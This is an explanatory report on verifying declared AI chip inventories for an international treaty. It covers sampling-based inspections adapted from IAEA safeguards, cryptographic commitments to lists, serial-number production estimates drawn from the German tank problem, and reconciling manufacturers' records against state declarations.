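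The length of the list barely affects the number of checks needed if the share of false entries stays the same. When 1 percent of entries are false, detecting the fraud takes 294 checks on a list of 10,000 and 299 on a list of a million. Dividing 3 by the share of false entries gives roughly the number of checks needed. But a fixed number of missing chips is much harder to find in a longer list. If 1,000 of a million entries are false, inspectors need about 2,990 checks.

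Inspectors therefore have to decide how many missing chips would matter. The IAEA calculates the equivalent number for nuclear material by dividing the amount whose loss it wants to detect by the amount in each item. In one of the manual's examples, a plant has 12,000 items, each containing 20 kg of uranium, and inspectors want to detect the loss of 1,500 kg. A thief would have to empty 75 items to take that much. If the inspectors accept a 5 percent chance of missing the loss, they need to check 470 items.

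Whether it is enough to check a random sample of the listed chips depends on what the treaty is meant to prevent. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that random audits of a chip register would probably be enough, because a data center capable of frontier training needs so many chips. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) uses the same reasoning for inspections of what chips have been computing. A forbidden training run uses many chips, so a random sample is likely to include at least one of them.

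That reasoning works when thousands of chips are missing, but not when only a few are. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans unmonitored clusters larger than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Inspectors would have to check about 17,100 of 100,000 listed chips to have a 95 percent chance of noticing that 16 were missing. For a loss of that size, they could reasonably accept a much lower chance of detection and rely on other evidence.

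Inspectors can also spread the checks over several visits. A visit with 100 checks has about a 63 percent chance of detecting fraud that involves 1 percent of the listed chips. If the fraud continues, three such visits with fresh random samples have a combined 95 percent chance of detecting it, and the first may do so months earlier than one large annual inspection would.

A clean sample does not prove that every entry is true. If inspectors check 298 entries and find nothing wrong, they have good evidence that the list does not contain 1,000 false entries, but very little evidence that it does not contain 10. A sample from the list also cannot reveal chips that were never on it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that checks on declared chips depend on how much of the total stock the monitoring covers.

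### Checks that sometimes fail

Real checks sometimes miss a false entry. Bevill, Krieger and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards*, separate the chance of selecting a false item from the chance of identifying it as false. If *p* is the chance that a check exposes a false entry once inspectors have drawn it, the required sample becomes approximately

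*n ≈ (N − (D − 1)/2) × (1 − b^(1/D)) ÷ p*

If 1,000 of 100,000 entries are false and a check detects a false entry only half the time (*p* = 0.5), inspectors need about 600 checks, compared with 298 for a perfect test. That is a modest amount of extra work. With only 10 false entries, they need about 51,800 checks. If *p* falls to 0.25, even checking the entire list leaves a 5.6 percent chance (0.75^10) of missing all ten.

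If a check has no chance of detecting a fake (*p* = 0), no sample is large enough to find one. Label checks on the dummy servers had this problem, since a replica with the right sticker passes every time.

The formula also assumes that each check fails independently, which is often wrong for electronic tests. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the operator has software that can fake every stored serial number. Then *p* is either 1 for every server in the building or 0 for every server, rather than 0.5 for each. The inspectors' 600 checks would have about a 50 percent chance of missing the fraud, and another 6,000 would barely reduce it. A second test that the same software cannot defeat, such as a device-key challenge or a look inside the case, would help more.

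A cheat will also hide missing chips where the tests are weakest. Suppose a list of 100,000 chips is half H100s and half A100s. Checking an H100 entry with device keys always exposes a false one, but checking a false A100 entry has only a 20 percent chance of exposing it. If inspectors divide 300 checks equally and all 1,000 false entries are listed as A100s, they have a 45 percent chance of finding any. Raising that chance to 95 percent takes about 740 checks on the A100s. If the false entries were all listed as H100s, about 150 checks on the H100s would give the same chance.

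According to Bevill and colleagues, the IAEA allows for such choices by calculating the detection probability for many ways of stealing the same amount, from emptying a few containers to taking a little from each of many, and reporting the lowest result. Their own method extends this to thefts from several groups of items at once. In an example with invented but realistic figures for a uranium enrichment plant, the thief's best plan was to take about a fifth of the material from one group and the rest from another, which gave the inspectors an 11.2 percent chance of detecting the theft.

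Splitting a theft across groups of items gives the cheat almost no advantage if checks are perfect and each group's sample is large enough to detect the whole theft were it all taken from that group. The IAEA's manual works through three ways of dividing a theft among the seven groups of items at a fuel plant, and the cheat's chance of escaping detection is between 4.3 and 4.9 percent in each case. For chips, this means inspectors should check the same share of the list at every site. If 100,000 chips are spread equally over ten sites, about 30 checks at each site are enough.

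### Drawing whole servers

If inspectors draw 298 chips at random from 12,500 eight-chip servers, almost all of the chips will be in different servers. Drawing 38 servers and checking all eight chips in each would save time and cover 304 chips, but it may provide little more evidence than checking one chip per server, because the list entries for chips in the same server are likely to be true or false together.

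Suppose again that 1,000 of the 100,000 chips are missing. If the operator took one chip from each of 1,000 servers, inspectors who sampled 38 servers would fail to detect the loss about 4 percent of the time. If it sold 125 complete servers, they would fail 68 percent of the time. An operator who knows that inspectors will count all eight chips in each server toward their sample size can choose to sell complete servers, which is also much less work.

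Inspectors can avoid this by applying the formula to servers instead of chips. With 125 false servers among 12,500, they need to draw 295 servers. They should still test all eight chips in each one, because this takes little extra work once they are there and lets them catch an operator who has removed one or two chips from many servers.

For the large Blackwell racks, the effect is even stronger. A list of 100,000 chips in racks of 72 covers about 1,389 racks, and 14 missing racks would hold just over 1,000 chips. Inspectors would have to draw about 267 racks, nearly a fifth of the total, to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of the 14. But a missing rack is much harder to conceal than a missing module, and a team could count all the racks and then look inside a sample of them.

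Plant-health inspectors have a similar problem, because pests in a shipment may be concentrated in a few boxes. *Methodologies for sampling of consignments*, one of the International Standards for Phytosanitary Measures, describes cluster sampling as a separate method and gives a separate calculation for pests that are bunched together.

The IAEA's distinction between gross and partial defects also applies when the listed item is a server. A gross defect would be an empty case or a replica, and a partial defect would be a real server with two of its eight modules missing. A quick look or a test on standby power can find a gross defect but may miss a partial one. For the uranium plant with 12,000 items, the manual's calculation gives 470 rough checks for gross defects and 96 precise measurements for partial ones. Fewer precise measurements are needed because a thief who takes only part of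 each item must take from many more items to steal the same amount, so a smaller sample is enough to find one.

### An inspection visit

A visit could go as follows:

1. The operator fixes the list at a set time, such as midnight every Sunday, and sends it to the inspectors. It records any later change in a dated log.
2. The inspectors announce which site they want to see a few hours before they arrive. The operator stops moving hardware there, except in emergencies.
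3. On arrival, a computer draws the sample of servers. Each side supplies a random number in a sealed envelope, and the computer combines the two, so neither side can choose the result.
4. The inspectors go to each server drawn, compare its label with the list, and read the stored serial numbers and positions while it is running.
5. They challenge the device key of every chip in the server and compare the replies with the public keys from the first visit. They cut outside connections or time the replies to guard against relays.
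6. They open a smaller random selection of the servers and examine the boards. For A100s, which have no device key, they examine every server in the sample and run a timed calculation.
7. They follow up every listed chip that they could not find or test.

The list has to be final before the inspectors draw their sample. Otherwise, the operator could delete the entries for missing chips or change their status to "in repair". If the inspectors sent the sample a week in advance, the operator would need real chips only in the sampled servers, and could borrow them from another site. Short notice, as under New START, makes this much harder.

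Inspectors can also challenge every listed H100 at once over a network, as in the earlier example of the two buildings, and save the sample for checks that need people, such as opening cases and looking for signs of tampering. If the physical work took half an hour per server, six inspectors could check 295 servers in about three working days. Baker roughly estimated that inspecting AI data centers would be about as expensive and disruptive as the nuclear inspections states already accept, or less so.

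Inspectors must not replace a missing chip with another from the list. Otherwise, an operator could remove every false entry from the sample by claiming that the chip is in repair. If 1 percent of the chips are away for repair, a sample of 300 will include about three, few enough to follow up individually. For each one, the inspectors can check the repair company's receipt, then visit the company or challenge the chip after it returns. If nobody can produce the chip or proof of its destruction within a fixed period, such as 90 days, the entry should count as false.

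They should also count the entries marked "in repair" and compare the total with the repair companies' files. An operator who used that status to hide 1,000 missing chips on a list of 100,000 would raise the number of such entries from the usual 1,000 to 2,000. The sample would contain about six such entries instead of three, which could easily be chance, but the discrepancy in the totals would be obvious.

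Spare chips need a different test because they are not running. Scher and Thiergart point out that it is easy to show that AI chips are idle, since they need racks, cooling and network equipment to work. But some spares could be dead boards with copied labels, so inspectors should start a random sample in a test server.

Under the IAEA's method, one false item in the sample counts as detection. The manual does not prescribe a response. Inspectors might check every item in the group, let the facility correct its records before another visit, or estimate how much the error affects the accounts. Chip inspectors could also estimate how many entries are false. If three of 298 randomly drawn entries are false, the best estimate is about 1,000 false entries on a list of 100,000, but the true figure could plausibly be between about 200 and 2,900. This result would justify a much larger sample, but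 it would not show whether the false entries came from typing errors or stolen chips.

### Committing to a list without publishing it

An operator may not want to give a foreign government a complete map of its data centers, and Nvidia may not want to reveal all its customers. Either could commit to a list without showing it by publishing a short fingerprint of the list, calculated with a hash function. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to change the text without changing the fingerprint. If Nvidia published the fingerprint on 1 June and showed inspectors the list in December, they could recalculate the fingerprint to confirm that the list had not changed.

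Inspectors who need only a sample would want a separate fingerprint for each entry, so that Nvidia could reveal 298 entries and keep the others private. But if each fingerprint is a plain hash of a serial number, an attacker can recover the serial numbers by hashing every possible one and looking for matches. If each of the seven characters in a Dell Service Tag can be any letter or digit, there are 36⁷, or about 78 billion, possibilities. A computer that tried a billion a second would finish in 78 seconds. A 13-digit number would take less than three hours, and less still if the maker issued its numbers in sequence.

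The remedy is to add a long random number to each entry before hashing it. If *H* is the hash function, *e* the entry and *r* a secret 256-bit random number, the published fingerprint is

*c* = *H*(*r*, *e*)

An attacker would now have to guess *r* as well, which is infeasible. When inspectors draw an entry, Nvidia gives them *e* and *r*, and they recalculate *c*. Nvidia can also publish a single fingerprint instead of 100,000. It hashes the fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and continues until one remains. To prove that an entry was on the list, Nvidia supplies that entry and the 17 other fingerprints needed to recalculate the final one.

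Hiding the list gives operators a new way to cheat. An operator that had sold 1,000 chips could replace their entries with second copies of entries for chips it still had. Each copy would pass inspection because the chip it lists is there. Inspectors would notice only if they drew both copies of the same entry, which has less than a 1 percent chance of happening in a sample of 298 from 100,000 entries. A device-key challenge to the whole site would reveal the duplication, since the chips that responded would have only 99,000 different keys.

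For chips without device keys, the operator could hash all the serial numbers with one secret key instead of a different random number for each, so that duplicates would have identical fingerprints. If the vendor used the same key, inspectors could compare the two companies' fingerprints to find mismatches without seeing the serial numbers. But anyone who obtained the key could guess the numbers as before, so the companies would have to keep it from both inspectors and outsiders. The companies could also conspire to submit the same false list. Inspectors still need to see the hardware, because a commitment proves only that a list has not changed since its owner committed to it.

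Vendors' contracts often require them to keep customer information confidential, and privacy laws such as the European Union's restrict the transfer of personal details, including the names of contacts in support files. China bars companies from giving data stored there to foreign authorities without approval. Each state would therefore probably have to pass a law requiring vendors to disclose the fields listed in the treaty and protecting them from liability for doing so.

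## Estimating how many chips are missing from the list

If inspectors check all 100,000 entries on a country's list and find every chip in its place, the country could still have 120,000 chips, or 200,000, because the check covers only listed chips. Inspectors need evidence about unlisted chips from outside the list, which can come from the hardware itself, the way its maker numbers it, or a list that somebody else compiled.

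### From the floor to the list

At a declared data center, inspectors can reverse the usual check by choosing a machine first and then looking for it on the list. To choose at random, they could walk through the building with a floor plan, number every rack position, and have a computer draw some of them. The draw should also include storeroom shelves and rack positions that the operator describes as empty. At each place drawn, the inspectors read the serial number of every chip and look for it in the list that the operator fixed before the visit. Examining the neighbors of servers already drawn from the list would be quicker, but an operator could defeat this by keeping unlisted servers in separate racks.

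The sample sizes are the same as for false entries, and the result can also be used to estimate the number of unlisted servers in the whole building. If 6 of 300 sampled servers are not on the list and the building holds 2,500, the best estimate is 50 unlisted servers, or 400 chips if each holds eight. The true number of unlisted servers is probably between about 20 and 100.

None of this applies to buildings that inspectors cannot enter. A state could keep 20,000 chips in an undeclared warehouse and still get a perfect result at every declared site. As in the nuclear cases, inspectors would probably need a tip from an intelligence agency to find the warehouse, and they would need the right to visit it. Baker notes that nuclear inspectors investigate suspected sites much more often in states that have accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement that makes such visits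 politically easier.

Scher and Thiergart expect secret data centers to be hard to detect. They also point out that advances in distributed training will let many data centers work together, so a state may not need a single conspicuous building. They would therefore rather track the chips, starting either from an initial declaration or from the factory.

### Estimating production from serial numbers

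If a factory numbers its products 1, 2, 3 and so on, a few of those numbers are enough to estimate how many it has made. Let *m* be the highest number anyone has observed and *k* the count of numbers observed. The estimated total is

*N ≈ m + m/k − 1*

Suppose inspectors have seen chips numbered 19, 40, 42 and 60. The 56 unseen numbers below 60 fall into four gaps, counting the stretch below 19 as one, so the average gap is 14. *The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (2026) uses these gaps to explain the formula: the true end of the series should be about one average gap above the highest number seen. This gives 60 + 14 = 74, the same as the formula's 60 + 15 − 1. In an example from Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II*, the highest of 15 numbers is 242, the estimate is 257 and the true total is 271.

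The estimate improves quickly with more serial numbers. With 10 numbers, the typical error is about 9 percent of the total, and with 100 it is about 1 percent, even if the factory has made millions of units.

Analysts at the American embassy in London began using serial numbers in early 1943 to estimate German war production. They started with tires and went on to tanks, trucks, guns and rockets. Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared the estimates with German records that became available after the war:

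| Month | Tanks per month, from serial numbers | Tanks per month, from German records | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 169 | 122 | +39% |
| June 1941 | 244 | 271 | −10% |
| August 1942 | 327 | 342 | −4% |

The usual intelligence methods had put production at 1,000 tanks for June 1940 and more than 1,500 for June 1941.

These results took more work than the formula suggests, because the chassis numbers did not form one continuous series. A central authority had given each manufacturer bands of numbers, and each new model started in a new block of a hundred, which left gaps at the ends of the blocks. The analysts estimated the size of the gaps from the last two digits of about 1,200 chassis numbers. For the Mark II tank, 42 percent of the sample ended in 00 to 25 and only 10 percent in 76 to 100, so the manufacturers must have left many blocks partly empty. Some of the numbers came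 from paperwork rather than tanks. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (2023) mentions captured repair-depot records that listed the chassis and engine numbers of repaired tanks.

Components were sometimes easier to count. In early 1944 the Allies had only two captured Panther tanks, but the rubber tires on the wheels carried mold numbers. The highest of about 20 numbers observed from one tire maker was 77, so the analysts estimated that the maker had about 80 molds. After working out how many wheels all the tire makers could produce, they concluded that Germany was building 270 Panthers a month, compared with 276 in the records.

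The failures are at least as relevant to chips. In Ruggles and Brodie's chart of individual estimates, every large error was an underestimate. Their figures for assault guns in 1942 and 1943 were 71 and 62 percent too low because the field teams had neglected to collect the markings. Their first estimate for the V-2 rocket was a minimum of 670, when Germany had built 1,900. Many of the uncounted rockets were early experimental ones that had their own series of numbers and that Germany had used up in tests. The analysts overestimated production of the V-1 flying bomb, which is not in the chart. They counted its components and estimated 18,000 bombs for June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had probably kept the real number to 6,000 or fewer.

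### When the formula works

The basic formula assumes that numbering starts at 1, that the factory skips no numbers, and that every unit is equally likely to turn up in the sample. Analysts can drop the first assumption. Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, extend the method to a series with an unknown starting point. If *s* is the difference between the highest and lowest numbers seen, the estimate becomes

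*N ≈ s + 2s/(k − 1) − 1*

The average step between neighboring numbers is *s*/(*k* − 1), and the formula adds one such step at each end.

Several factories with separate ranges are a bigger problem, because an analyst might count the gaps between the ranges as production. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (2024) finds that knowing the gaps can reduce the mean squared error of the estimate by several orders of magnitude when there are few samples compared with gaps. It concludes that a producer that wants to hide its output should keep the gaps secret.

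A random sample is also hard to get. Aircraft tires made up about 15 percent of German tire production but almost 60 percent of the first sample, because many came from planes shot down over Britain. The analysts had to treat aircraft and truck tires separately. Chips that reach dealers and repair shops are likely to be older than average, so inspectors who relied on them could miss the highest serial numbers and underestimate production.

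### How makers number accelerators

Makers of computer hardware often put the factory and the date in the serial number. Nvidia (2022) describes the format for its Jetson Xavier NX, a small module for robots and other devices. The number has 13 digits: three for the contract manufacturer, two for the week, two for the year, and six for a count that rises by one with each unit built that week.

Nvidia's data-center GPUs may follow the same rule. The software examples in Nvidia's guide to finding GPU serial numbers show five, including 1560220011008. Read as a Jetson number, this would be the 11,008th unit that manufacturer 156 built in week 2 of 2020. All five contain a possible week and a year from 2019 to 2022, which would be an unlikely coincidence if the digits meant something else. But this is an inference, and one sample in the guide does not fit it, a baseboard whose number indicates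 week 17 of 2019 but whose stated production date is in April 2021.

Another GPU in the examples has the number 1560220012233, from the same manufacturer and week. If both numbers are real, the formula gives about 18,300 units for that week. This estimate is shaky because the two GPUs were in one server and may have come from the same delivery. The count might also cover everything the manufacturer built for Nvidia that week, including cards unrelated to AI.

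Other companies have similar systems:

| Maker and product | What the serial number contains | Size of the count |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, Jetson Xavier NX | Manufacturer, week, year, count | Six digits |
| Huawei, servers | Product code, manufacturer, year and month, count | Six characters |
| MiTAC, servers sold without all their parts | Manufacturer, year, product code, week, count | 0001 to 9999 |

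The Huawei format comes from a server manual (Huawei, 2020). Huawei also shows where to find the serial number on an Atlas 800, a server for AI training. That number identifies the server, so inspectors would need to learn separately how Huawei numbers the Ascend boards inside. The third format comes from MiTAC Computing's *HOWTO CHECK PRODUCTION DATE VIA SERIAL NUMBER*.

If serial numbers restart every week, inspectors need a separate estimate for each manufacturer and week. Three manufacturers working all year would create 156 series. With 10 random numbers from each series, inspectors could add up the estimates and expect the annual total to be within about 1 percent of the true number, since most of the errors would cancel out. With only 100 numbers in total, many series would have none and would add nothing to the sum, so the result would be far too low.

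The date is useful even without statistics. If a factory declares that it stopped making AI chips in week 20, one genuine chip from week 30 disproves the declaration.

A maker can also prevent such estimates by randomizing its serial numbers. Apple's serial numbers used to show where and when it had made a product, but 9to5Mac reported that from early 2021 new products would have 10 random characters instead. Chips already sold would keep their old numbers, so a change of format would prevent estimates only of later production.

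### When inspectors would need the estimate

Estimating the number of chips from a sample of serial-number labels is useful when the maker is outside the agreement, or when inspectors suspect that a maker inside it has left chips out of its production file. Nvidia knows how many H100s it has made, so the estimate adds nothing if inspectors have its complete file and trust it.

Suppose a factory makes 12,000 chips in a week, declares 10,000 and sends the other 2,000 to a secret site. If it numbered them all in one series and picked the secret ones at random, the declared chips would have numbers scattered between 1 and 12,000. Inspectors could examine 100 declared chips and estimate a total of about 12,000 without seeing a secret one.

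Inspectors can also ask the maker for the last number it issued each week. A genuine chip with a higher number than the last one declared for its week would prove that the file was incomplete. Missing numbers within the declared range would need explaining too, though some would belong to boards that failed their factory tests.

A careful cheat could evade this method by numbering the 2,000 secret chips 10,001 to 12,000, or by giving them a separate series like the one used for experimental V-2s. The method therefore works best on chips made before anyone expected inspectors to study their serial numbers. It also estimates how many chips the factory ever made, so inspectors would still have to find out how many had been scrapped or exported.

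### Comparing two lists

Two incomplete lists can give an estimate of how many chips are on neither. Suppose one list has 8,000 serial numbers, another has 5,000, and 4,000 are on both. The first list contains 4,000 of the 5,000 chips on the second, or 80 percent. If it also contains 80 percent of all the chips, the total is 8,000 ÷ 0.8 = 10,000. In general, for lists of *a* and *b* chips with *c* in common,

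*N ≈ a × b ÷ c*

The two lists together contain 9,000 different chips, so the estimate implies that another 1,000 are on neither. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. Unlike estimating a fleet's size from its repair returns, this calculation doesn't require assuming a failure rate.

The estimate assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that being on one list does not change a chip's chance of being on the other. Deliberately hiding chips breaks this assumption. Suppose a country has 14,000 chips and its government keeps 4,000 of them off both lists. If the lists have 8,000 and 5,000 entries, with 4,000 in common, the estimate is 10,000, and it would be the same if the government had hidden 40,000 chips.

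Two lists of 8,000 and 5,000 chips, drawn independently from a total of 14,000, would have about 2,860 chips in common. The actual overlap is larger because the same chips are missing from both lists, and a larger overlap makes the estimate lower.

Most vendor records share this problem. An owner who avoids the support file will probably avoid Nvidia's monitoring software for the same reason. A third list would help inspectors find out which lists tend to miss the same chips, but they still could not see a chip missing from all three.

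Other errors raise the estimate instead. If typing mistakes prevented 400 of the 4,000 matches, the estimate would rise to about 11,100. Lists that cover different groups of owners can produce much larger errors. The official support file and the records of an independent repair shop in Shenzhen might have only 500 chips in common, because owners who can get official repairs have little reason to use the shop. If the two lists had 8,000 and 5,000 entries, the formula would give 80,000 chips.

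Inspectors could reduce both kinds of error by matching records on more than one identifier and by making separate estimates for cloud companies, universities and other groups of owners. If the lists depend on the owners' cooperation, inspectors should treat the result as a probable minimum. An estimate well above the declared number of chips would justify an investigation, but one that matched it would be only weak evidence that the state had declared all its chips.

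### Serial numbers that no state claims

Inspectors don't need independent lists if one list contains every chip. The maker can provide that list, since it gave each chip its number. Let *M* be all the serial numbers the maker has issued, *D* the numbers that states declare, and *X* the numbers of chips that somebody has verified as destroyed. The unclaimed numbers are

*U = M − (D ∪ X)*

A comparison might go as follows:

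1. The makers submit every serial number they have issued, including those of boards that failed at the factory.
2. Each state submits the numbers of all the chips on its territory. Chips in transit or repair stay on their owner's list.
3. Inspectors match the lists and correct simple errors, such as missing zeros.
4. They set aside any number that two states have claimed, and any declared number that the maker says it never issued.
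5. They look up the last known holder of each unclaimed chip in the sales and support files.
6. The holder must produce the chip, a receipt from the next owner or proof of destruction. If there is a next owner, the inspectors repeat the question there.

Suppose the makers have issued a million serial numbers. States declare 930,000 of them, and inspectors have verified that the chips bearing another 40,000 were destroyed. That leaves 30,000 unaccounted for. If 18,000 of those are spread among thousands of small buyers, careless paperwork may explain most of the gap. If the other 12,000 were last recorded with three resellers, the inspectors should start with those resellers.

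Concealment affects this comparison differently from an estimate based on overlap. When a state leaves a chip off its declaration, the chip's number becomes unclaimed and attracts attention. The state could avoid this by declaring the 12,000 hidden chips at a site where they are not present. This would lengthen the list to 942,000 numbers, but the added entries would be false, and about 230 random checks across the whole list would have a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them.

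Inspectors can use serial numbers that the maker says it never issued to check the maker's list. Most of these numbers will probably be typing errors or forgeries, but if inspectors examine a chip bearing one and find it genuine, the list is incomplete. They can also compare the maker's total with the foundry's count of good dies and with deliveries of the memory that goes into each package. A maker that wanted to hide chips would need those suppliers to falsify their records too.

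### Gaps in the maker's list

Chipmakers outside the agreement submit no list, so their chips never appear as unclaimed. If China stayed out, inspectors would learn nothing about Ascend chips by comparing Nvidia's and AMD's files. They would have to rely on the foundry's records, if they could get them, and on estimates from the serial numbers of chips they managed to examine.

False scrapping, which can balance an operator's books, also defeats this comparison. A false certificate of destruction moves a working chip's number from *U* to *X*, and nobody asks about it again. Inspectors should keep the numbers of destroyed chips permanently and compare them with later repairs, seizures and device-key replies. They can also compare scrapping rates between owners. If most companies scrap about 1 percent of their chips each year and one scraps 6 percent, they should check its certificates more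 closely.

Chips sold before good records begin are probably the largest gap in the list at first. Nvidia may still have the serial number of an A100 it shipped in 2020, but the last known holder might be a reseller that has since closed. The current owner may have bought the chip legally and had no duty to keep the papers. Each of these chips matters less, since an A100 has about a third of an H100's peak speed for typical AI calculations, but 100,000 A100s missing from the list would equal more than 30,000 H100s in peak speed.

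States could offer a registration period in which owners of old chips would not have to explain how they got them. Some owners would come forward if registration also gave them access to repairs, but owners of secret data centers would not. Inspectors should report unclaimed chips separately by model and year. Otherwise, an uncertainty of 100,000 old chips could hide a discrepancy of 5,000 recent ones with good records.
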